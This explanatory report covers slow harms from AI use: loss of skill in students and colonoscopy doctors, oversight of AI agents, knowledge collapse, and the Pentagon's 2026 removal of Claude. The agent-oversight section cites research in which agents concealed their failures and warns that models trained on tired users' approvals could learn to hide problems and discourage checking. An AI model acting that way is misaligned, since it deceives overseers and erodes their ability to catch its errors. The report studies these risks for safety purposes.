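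Dolan (2026) describes an experiment in which students who studied new material with AI tended to remember less of it weeks later. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 10-week study of 32 undergraduates learning a web programming tool, in which those who relied more on AI acquired less skill. This finding is only a correlation, and weaker students may rely on AI more because they are struggling.

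School grades are poor evidence of whether using AI weakens students' skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports a pilot analysis in which students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, so the gap can't be attributed to AI.

People who never learn a skill cannot later check a system that uses it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* argues that there could be too few senior programmers, because companies hire fewer beginners and those they hire learn less. The shortage would take years to appear, since a company that stops training beginners today still has the experts it trained ten years ago.

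### Losing a skill already learned

The largest set of randomised trials tested skills that most participants had learned at school. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Participants worked through a set of problems, and some had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model the answers, so a participant could type "answer?" and get a correct solution. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

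| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, control group | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, though in the second experiment the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying.

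The first trial probably overstated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had failed to solve at least 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed a quarter of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, leaving more weak participants among the AI users. In the second trial, they based exclusions on a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap between the groups shrank from 16 percentage points to 6.

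How people used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who ignored the AI solved 89%. The groups had scored similarly beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap in results.

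The trials are better evidence of a drop in effort than of a lost skill. People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, and the control group had just had more practice solving problems alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels harder. They warn that such effects could build up over months or years and be hard to reverse, but they measured performance only a few minutes after people stopped using AI.

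Evidence about experts comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether doctors had the tool, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

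Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well) of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The drop also affects how to read earlier trials of these tools. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days when they used AI, so a trial confined to that period would have shown a gain of 2.9 points over days without it. Yet 25.3% is lower than the rate before the centres had the tool, although that difference could be due to chance. Using AI may have made the doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, which would make the tool look better than it is.

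Other explanations are possible, because this was a before-and-after comparison. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study nearly doubled, so doctors may have been busier or seen different patients. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest, as they would if those initial rates had been high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas (those more likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change.

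Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill in Norway. Thirteen doctors, seven of them inexperienced, performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

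| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after starting to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian study found no statistically significant differences between its first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a fall of up to about 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. The best estimate for Poland was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, and a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so their improvement could have hidden a loss of skill.

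Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may fade once people stop relying on the tool. That would make it fairly easy to reverse, but most workplaces that adopt AI keep it, and their staff would stay in the position of the Polish doctors. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the tool, so they may never have relied on it much.

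Some other research on colonoscopy suggests that doctors may learn from using AI. In a three-year study, Okumura and colleagues found that detection rates without AI held steady after doctors began using it, and an editorial on the study was titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. However, Pedersen and colleagues note that three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, reported that training with AI improved the quality of their later examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical reasoning and AI, identified direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

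### Losing the ability to judge AI output

None of these experiments tested how well people find mistakes in an AI system's work. The colonoscopy studies come closest, because doctors get no help from the AI in finding a polyp it has missed. If the catch rate of the reviewers in the worked example fell by a fifth, as the Polish doctors' detection rate did, the reviewers would catch 64% of errors instead of 80%. Undetected errors would rise from 1.0% to 1.8% of cases even if the system stayed the same.

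In other work, people can get worse at a task without getting worse at judging the result. A programmer who has grown slow at writing code may still spot bugs quickly, so the drop in unaided performance that Liu and colleagues measured need not mean a drop in evaluative skill. People can also lack the skill to judge the result from the start. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri and Houck (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described doing work with AI that had been beyond their reach. Some said they had learned new skills this way, but a developer working in an unfamiliar field is also less able to check the result. Choudhuri and Houck conclude that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves developers to do the judging.

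Reviewers can also miss errors they are able to recognise, because people tend to stop watching closely when a system usually gets things right. This tendency is called automation complacency. Budzyń and colleagues suspect something similar in their doctors, who may have become less motivated and less focused when they had to work without AI. They cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The British Society of Echocardiography warns in its position statement on heart ultrasound, *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, that operators who need not stay engaged can come to rely too much on a system and make more errors.

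Complacency and skill loss look the same in the records because both reduce the number of errors that reviewers catch. A complacent reviewer may recover with a break or a reason to pay attention, but one who has lost the skill needs months of practice, and the organisation may no longer have anyone who can teach it.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without AI for a year, then giving everyone the same AI outputs with known errors planted in them. By the statistical standards used earlier for diffuse harms, detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 72% would take about 440 planted errors per group, or somewhat more because reviewers differ in ability. That is far smaller than the sample of tens of thousands of people needed to detect a change of 0.02 standard deviations in wellbeing.

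### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks, such as editing files or making purchases, with little human direction, but its user often has to approve its actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this kind of oversight gradually makes people worse at it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over. The operator is left with the rare and difficult cases while losing the practice needed to handle them.

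The problem starts when agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. If an agent asks for 200 approvals a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, its user meets a harmful request about once every five days. Approving everything unread would be correct 99.9% of the time, so the user comes to see reading the requests as a waste of effort.

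Even careful users may be unable to keep up with an agent, which produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can review them. Several agents working together may also fail to pass on information that one of them needed. Users then take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

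Weak oversight may also affect how developers train the next model. Developers often treat approval as a sign of success, but a tired user will approve a confident, easy-to-skim summary more readily than a detailed one that raises doubts. A model trained on such approvals would learn to write summaries that discourage checking. Approval also becomes a less reliable sign of success as users get worse at judging the work. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed their failures, and they warn that an agent able to predict what its user won't inspect could hide a problem.

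They propose ways to measure this loss of skill. An organisation can check whether people spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, or disagree with the agent less often. Both signs would also appear if the agent had improved, so neither is conclusive. Planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch is more informative. In the worked example, disagreement falls from 4.0% to 1.4%, which looks like progress, but reviewers would catch about 94 of 200 planted errors in year 5, compared with 160 at the start.

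The paper by Mitchell and colleagues is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Much of the research behind it concerns chatbots, older automation and users' own accounts of losing focus. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while it runs, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without measuring how well the same people catch errors over several years.

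### Whether people notice their own decline

The chess students knew the button was bad for them. One told the researchers that it "won't win me games against humans later on", and INSEAD Knowledge, a journal from the business school where one of the researchers works, describes them as "fully aware" that they relied on it too much. They used it more and more anyway. In *Taking the Easy Way Out* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Levine model a similar temptation, faced by a researcher with AI. If resisting an easy option takes effort, having AI available can leave the researcher worse off even if they never use it.

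It is easier for people to recognise that they overuse AI than that they have lost a skill. A student can count how often they press a button, and a chess player soon finds out by losing to people, but someone who always works with AI gets no such sign. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites research from 2024 suggesting that people may not notice the skill they lose through AI, and Liu and colleagues argue that people who never work alone don't learn what they are capable of. The Polish results surprised Marcin Romańczyk, one of the doctors who ran the study, according to Fortune (2025). This is only one person's reaction, but it fits the idea that people have trouble seeing such losses in themselves.

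None of this evidence measures how well people notice their own decline in skill. Researchers could easily measure it by asking participants to predict their scores before a test without AI. If people who had used AI overestimated their scores by more than others did, their own sense of competence would be a poor warning.

### When giving up a skill is safe

People have given up many skills without much regret. Few office workers can do long division quickly, and calculators have made this harmless for most purposes. Responding to the Polish study, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre gave one side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified", but added that an unsupervised AI system could repeat its own mistakes on a massive scale.

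In the worked example, the system and its reviewers together let through errors in 1.0% of cases at the start. If the reviewers lost all their skill, the system alone would have to err in no more than 1% of cases to match that. If they still caught 47% of errors, it could err in up to about 1.9%. By this rough test, a good enough system makes the reviewers' skill unnecessary, provided that it stays that good and that someone can either keep it running or keep people who are able to take over.

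Some skills also matter because people need them to learn others. Liu and colleagues say that people who don't understand fractions can't go on to algebra, even though fractions look like something to leave to a machine. Pilots face Bainbridge's problem because the autopilot hands over control when something unusual happens. Fortune cites earlier evidence from aviation that professionals have relied on automation at the expense of safety.

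People can often use AI without losing the skill. Chess students who got a signal that a best move existed learned about twice as much as those who could have the move shown to them. Bastani suggests making learners wait, perhaps 30 seconds, before they see a hint, or limiting the number of hints. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that professional Go players did not change their strategy after watching the program AlphaGo beat a top player, but began to make better decisions once other programs let them see the reasoning behind the moves. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, AI can also lead people to build more skill in some cases.

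Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that don't try to reduce over-reliance. A developer who optimises for approval ratings will therefore tend to remove the friction that protects people's skills.

People have to judge whether a system is reliable enough to replace a skill. This is easy with a calculator, because anyone can compare its answer with another calculator's. For a colonoscopy tool, doctors can count the cancers that appear after a clear examination, but this takes years. For an assistant that gives personal advice or drafts legal arguments, the only way to measure errors may be to rely on the judgment of people who know the subject, and these are the people whose skill the assistant would replace.

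## How shared knowledge narrows when many people rely on the same systems

If one doctor or programmer loses the skill to check an AI system, colleagues who still have it can catch the system's mistakes. This works only while enough people keep working things out for themselves and sharing what they learn. Each of them can save effort by asking an AI system instead, but most of the resulting harm falls on others. Researchers fear that the knowledge people share, and that AI systems learn from, will shrink or narrow over time, an outcome they call knowledge collapse.

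### When copying stops paying

The anthropologist Alan Rogers described a similar problem in 1988. In his model, each member of a population either learns the right behaviour through effort or copies a random person from the previous generation without that effort. A copier is right only if that person was right and the world has not changed since. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems and the people who write the text those systems learn from.

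The table gives the long-run result when being right has a payoff of 1, learning reduces the payoff by 0.4, and the right behaviour changes in one generation out of ten.

| Share who learn for themselves | Payoff to a learner | Payoff to a copier | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.90 (for the first to copy) | 0.60 |
| 45% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 17% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
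| 10% | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Copying spreads because copiers get higher payoffs than people who learn for themselves, and at first the whole group gains. The average payoff peaks when about 45% of people still learn for themselves, but copiers are still ahead at that point, so people keep switching. They stop when about 17% still learn, and by then the average payoff has fallen back to 0.60, its level before anyone copied.

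In Le's version, people ask an AI system instead of copying a person, and the cost of learning for themselves determines how reliable the system ends up. If that cost is 0.4, they keep asking until the system is right only 60% of the time. At that point, checking each answer and learning for themselves only when it fails would earn 0.84 minus the cost of checking. This beats both always asking and always learning for themselves if a check costs less than 0.24. But checking takes skill at evaluating answers, which people may be losing.

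### How rare knowledge disappears

Le also measured model collapse, an effect that occurs when AI systems learn from the output of earlier ones. In one experiment, Le trained a simple program, which predicts each word from the two before it, on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. A second program then learned from the first one's output, and so on for 12 generations. By the end, the training text contained only 20% of its original rare words. It kept 49% when 10% of each generation's text was fresh text from Darwin, and 75% when 30% was.

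Chance alone accounts for almost all of this loss. A word that appears once in 30,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 30,000 words. For a word that appears ten times, the chance is about 1 in 22,000, so rare knowledge is lost first.

Developers can avoid this loss by keeping the original text, and Le found no loss when each generation also learned from all the earlier text. Keeping old text helps less when facts change. Le trained a language model on 2,000 invented facts and altered some of them every generation. The faster the facts changed, the more outdated answers the model gave. These experiments used small systems, and no developer trains only on a predecessor's output, so they show what gets lost first but not how fast it happens in practice.

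People may narrow their own knowledge in a similar way. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates a community whose members choose between traditional methods, which draw on the full range of knowledge, and a cheaper AI-assisted process, which draws mostly on the centre of that range. With a 20% discount on the AI process, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. In one of Peterson's examples, reported by The Decoder, someone asks an AI system what causes inflation and it answers "monetary policy". The answer isn't false, but it leaves out other causes. People in the simulation can pay for rarer knowledge if they think it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on whether they realise what they are missing.

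### The economics of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, explain why people might stop producing shared knowledge at all. In their model, a person's expected payoff from a decision is

a × G(X) + b × G(X) × G(Y) − cost of effort

X is how precisely the community knows generally useful things, such as how a disease works. Y is how precisely a person knows their own case, such as a patient's symptoms. G(X) and G(Y) are the chances that each estimate is close enough to be useful, and a and b are fixed weights. Because the second term multiplies the two chances, knowing one's own case is worth nothing without general knowledge.

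When people make an effort to learn, they add both to their knowledge of their own situation and to the knowledge everyone shares. Each person's contribution to shared knowledge is too small to affect their own payoff, so they ignore it when deciding how much effort to make. Shared knowledge also loses some of its value every period because the world changes. An AI system that gives personal recommendations directly improves people's knowledge of their own situation, so they gain less from further effort and make less of it. Their decisions improve at once, but shared knowledge starts to decline, which makes effort even less worthwhile.

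Whether X stops falling depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how sharply people cut their effort when they benefit less from it. The critical value is 4. When X is already small, cutting it to a quarter halves the benefit of effort, and with an elasticity of 4, people then make one-sixteenth of the effort (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). The effort needed to keep X steady also falls to one-sixteenth. Below 4, people make more than enough effort to maintain X and it recovers, while above 4 they make too little and it shrinks towards zero.

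In the second case, if the AI system is accurate enough, shared knowledge disappears whatever its starting level. With a less accurate system, shared knowledge settles at a high level if it starts above a tipping point and disappears if it starts below. More accurate AI raises that tipping point. The harm would be hard to reverse because, if a regulator restored an earlier, less accurate system after shared knowledge had fallen below that system's tipping point, shared knowledge would keep falling.

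In the model in Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), people's long-run welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a point and then falls. Whenever collective knowledge can collapse, the best accuracy for very large communities is at least 80% of the level that causes the collapse. A regulator aiming for the best outcome would therefore be operating close to the collapse level without having measured it. The model implies a temporary moratorium on such AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy.

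*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) argues that this remedy is politically infeasible and objects to several of the model's assumptions. Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, on which the result depends. An elasticity of 4 means that people cut their effort by about a third when the payoff to effort falls by 10%. This seems high for doctors, whose training is compulsory, but less so for someone looking up a tax rule. The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension, and some general knowledge then survives even in the worst case. They argue that their main results hold as long as AI-generated data is not a perfect substitute for human effort.

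### Beliefs that return as evidence

Shared knowledge can also go wrong while people remain confident in it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how an AI system could entrench a false belief across a whole population. (Lock-in here means that beliefs become fixed, not that people cannot remove a system.) In its model, many users estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy observations. An assistant combines their estimates and reports the result back. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own views, so they count those views twice. The assistant then learns from the strengthened views, and the cycle repeats.

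Multiply the number of users by the weight the assistant gives each user's belief and the weight each user gives the assistant's. The group finds the truth if the product is 1 or less, and becomes certain of something false if it is greater. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1.

The product is the factor by which recycled confidence grows each time it passes through the assistant. At 0.9, less than 1% of that confidence remains after 50 passes, while at 1.1 it grows 117-fold. New observations arrive at a steady rate, so in the second case they soon have almost no influence, and the group is left believing whatever its early errors suggested. A product above 1 looks easy to reach with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues caution that trust tends to shrink as a group grows. They also note that the model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI system learns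 from sources other than its users.

Researchers used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people discussing four contested political and social topics. The simulated people consulted an authority that, unknown to them, only summarised their own views. On all four topics, they converged on a position near one extreme. However, the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and language models may defer to an authority more readily than people do.

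Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages from WildChat, a record of a year of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at each of three dates when the chat site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six estimates pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

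Users may have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, or something else may have changed around the update dates. What people ask a chatbot is also only a rough guide to what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they are uncertain what caused the drops. A company could test whether an update causes such a drop by giving it to a random half of its users.

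### The decline of public question-and-answer sites

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions in public, is the best-documented case of people withdrawing from a shared source. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, reviewed by Kallel and El Louadi, found that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The study compared Stack Overflow with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted, so a general decline in online forums probably doesn't explain the drop.

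It is less clear how much knowledge the public lost. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) tracked Stack Overflow questions from 2020 to 2025. The decline in easy questions was almost entirely confined to topics where the site already had plenty of material, while difficult questions became more common on all topics. Many of the missing questions may therefore already have had good answers. But research cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) found that the decline was concentrated among newer users. If those users would have become the site's experts, the loss will appear only years from now.

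People may also have moved their questions to private places, such as chats with an assistant or a company's internal pages. Kallel and El Louadi point out that researchers can't distinguish this from a real loss of knowledge using the Stack Overflow figures. Even if the knowledge survives in these private places, outsiders can't read it or correct mistaken answers.

Trends on other sites show that timing can mislead. On Ethereum Stack Exchange, a similar site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). But the site's experts had begun to leave before code-capable chat assistants arrived at the end of 2022. Users with the highest reputation scores wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and only 10.9% in 2022. Interest in Ethereum may also have changed for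 reasons unrelated to AI.

Reddit shows no fall comparable to Stack Overflow's. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined communities whose questions a chatbot could answer directly, and its estimate rules out any decline larger than 3.4%. Earlier research had reported an 8.3% fall in Reddit's advice communities. One possible reason for the difference between the two sites is that people go to Reddit partly for conversation.

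Wikipedia seems to follow the Stack Overflow pattern. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that people read and wrote fewer articles in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute for Wikipedia. The drop in reading is hard to interpret, because AI systems learn from Wikipedia and may pass its contents on. I find the drop in writing more worrying, though the topics ChatGPT handles well may be those whose articles were already fairly complete.

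### Writing and opinions that grow more alike

In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, some people received story ideas from an AI model before writing a short story. Readers rated their stories as more creative than those written without help, but the stories were also more similar to one another. The AI ideas all came from the same source in a single session, so the experiment may overstate the effect on people who choose their own questions and use different assistants.

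In a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues, essays by people who used ChatGPT resembled one another more than essays by people who did not. The study was small and short, and it used set essay tasks, where similar answers are likely anyway. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, writing with a biased assistant shifted people's opinions. If millions of people used the same biased assistant, their opinions could converge, but the experiment measured individuals, not a population.

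People's writing can also become more alike when AI writes none of it. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article unaided. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article, although its list of films came from ChatGPT. Journalists who rely on Google's top results can also end up writing similar articles, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

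### Depending on a few AI systems

When most people use the same few AI systems, a small flaw in one of them reaches many people. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call this monoculture and list it among the risks that developers cannot predict by testing a model before release.

A group can become less accurate even as each of its members becomes more accurate. Suppose five advisers answer yes-or-no questions alone, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then wrong on only 0.86% of questions. If all five start following the same AI system, which is wrong 5% of the time, each adviser's error rate halves. But they now make the same mistakes, so the vote is wrong on 5% of questions, nearly six times as often as before.

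The advisers also stop disagreeing. When they worked separately and one was wrong, the chance that the other four were wrong too was only 1 in 10,000, so somebody almost always objected. When they share a system, nobody objects even if all five are wrong. This harm is self-concealing, meaning that it damages the means by which people would notice it.

Advisers read the same textbooks and websites, so their errors are never fully independent, and the real loss would be smaller than in the example. If the shared system were wrong less than 0.86% of the time, the panel would be better off using it. The danger is greatest when a system is more accurate than any one person but less accurate than a group of people who think separately.

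Several AI systems are better than one only if they make different mistakes. Language models tend to generate only a small part of the range of opinions found in the world, according to research cited in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025). In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) modelled an AI system that is retrained on the beliefs of people who have learned from it. If it is retrained too quickly, no choice of training data reliably improves what people learn, because much of the data reflects the system's own earlier output. In their model, separate systems for particular communities or topics improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system leaves people worse informed about at least one topic.

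### Where AI adds to what people know

AI also gives people knowledge they would not otherwise have had. Kallel and El Louadi cite field research in which customer-support staff resolved problems faster with an AI assistant, and the least experienced gained most. In the study by Costello and colleagues, conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. A researcher who uses AI to predict a protein's structure adds directly to general knowledge, which the basic economic model assumes cannot happen.

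Most of these gains go to individuals, so the group could still lose. In the economic model, each person's decisions also improve at first. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the argument would fail if people systematically used the effort they save to produce other public knowledge. The rise in difficult questions on Stack Overflow may be a sign of this, but a question adds to public knowledge only when someone answers it. On the Ethereum site, the median wait for an answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours between 2022 and 2025.

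## How a deployed system becomes costly or politically hard to remove

People who have noticed a slow harm and traced it to an AI system still have to remove the system. In the earlier example, the cost of removal was assumed to double every two years. Several things can make it grow. Switching to a substitute takes time and money. Organisations rebuild their work around a system, and they lose the staff and products that could replace it. Some systems have network effects, meaning that each user gains more as other people join. Users also grow attached to a system, and the firms and voters who gain from it try to keep it.

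### How far AI has spread

Social media platforms had 5.24 billion active users in late 2025, and a typical user spent more than two hours a day on them, according to figures cited in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). Organisations are also adopting AI assistants. Anthropic says that about 500 federal, state and local government organisations in the US use Claude, and that use by federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports these figures and notes that nobody has independently verified them.

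These numbers are a poor measure of lock-in because they measure how many people use a system, not how much work would stop without it. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can stop at any time, but an organisation that has connected a model to its databases and written software around it has to rebuild that software first.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Defense Department had to remove Claude, an AI model that many of its staff relied on and that the US government and military had used since 2024. The department wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic, its developer, insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude, and the department soon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The order arose from a dispute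 over terms of use, not from a slow harm, but removing a harmful model would involve much the same work.

On 6 March the department's chief information officer told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and said she would consider exceptions only for critical work with no viable alternative (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Another official estimated that it would take more than a month just to start replacing the tools in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped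 using Anthropic's products. Removal took 220 days, 39 more than Hegseth had allowed.

Accounts of the last few weeks conflict. Michael said that the Maven Smart System, a platform run by Palantir that helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets, had moved off Claude "months ago". But several people told the BBC that staff were still using Claude a week before the October announcement, and that it was part of Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Michael had a reason to report progress, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

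Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, describes several obstacles:

- Switching costs. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.
- Rebuilt work. Maven contained prompts and automated workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers would also lose the agents they had created to search large amounts of data.
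- Missing alternatives. Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the department's classified systems when the order came. Some staff went back to querying large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

The department finished sooner than Saunders had estimated, so either the estimate was too high for these systems or officials shortened the certification. Staff could fall back on Excel because many had presumably used it before Claude arrived. After ten years of using an AI model, an organisation might have few people left who could do the work without it.

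Some people also delayed on purpose. Staff "slow-rolled" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to wait in the hope of a settlement. Waiting made sense for each of them, since a settlement would have made switching pointless. People will therefore carry out a correction more slowly if they expect it to be reversed.

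Officials and contractors described the effect of losing Claude as lost productivity, but none of them gave a total. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. That comparison overstates the effect of losing Claude, because the official blamed the gap on the department's general AI platform, which doesn't let staff build agents. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude.

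Switching models also makes part of a reviewer's skill at spotting errors less useful, because that part is specific to the old model. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* worried that people would keep checking for Claude's errors while the new model made different ones. The heaviest users would be the most exposed, since they had learned Claude's weaknesses best.

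The department removed one supplier but did not reduce its dependence on AI. It signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. One official told Vincent that staff had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Switching suppliers would correct a fault peculiar to Claude but not a harm that all such models cause, such as a gradual loss of skill among their users.

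### How chance can pick the worse system

Hegseth could order a whole department to switch, but nobody can give that order to all the buyers in a market, and they can end up together on a system that most of them would not have chosen. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist Brian Arthur, explains how this happens, using a model in which people choose between two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges. A gauge is more useful to a railway when more of the lines it connects to use the same one. An AI assistant may improve in a similar way as other companies build add-ons for it and more workers learn to use it.

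Suppose, with made-up numbers, that companies choose one at a time between assistants A and B. Half are better suited to A and half to B. Each customer an assistant already has adds 1 to its value.

| | Starting value of A | Starting value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies suited to A | 10 | 6 |
| Companies suited to B | 7 | 9 |

A is the better assistant on average, at 8.5 against 7.5 for B. The companies arrive in random order, and in this run most of the early ones happen to be suited to B.

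| Company | Suited to | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Customers of A and B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 7 | 9 | B | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | B | 7 | 10 | B | 0 and 2 |
| 3 | A | 10 | 8 | A | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | B | 8 | 11 | B | 1 and 3 |
| 5 | B | 8 | 12 | B | 1 and 4 |
| 6 | B | 8 | 13 | B | 1 and 5 |
| 7 | B | 8 | 14 | B | 1 and 6 |
| 8 | A | 11 | 12 | B | 1 and 7 |

The eighth company is suited to A but chooses B, because B's lead of five customers outweighs the company's preference. Every later company also chooses B. If A had pulled three customers ahead at any point, all the companies after that would have chosen A.

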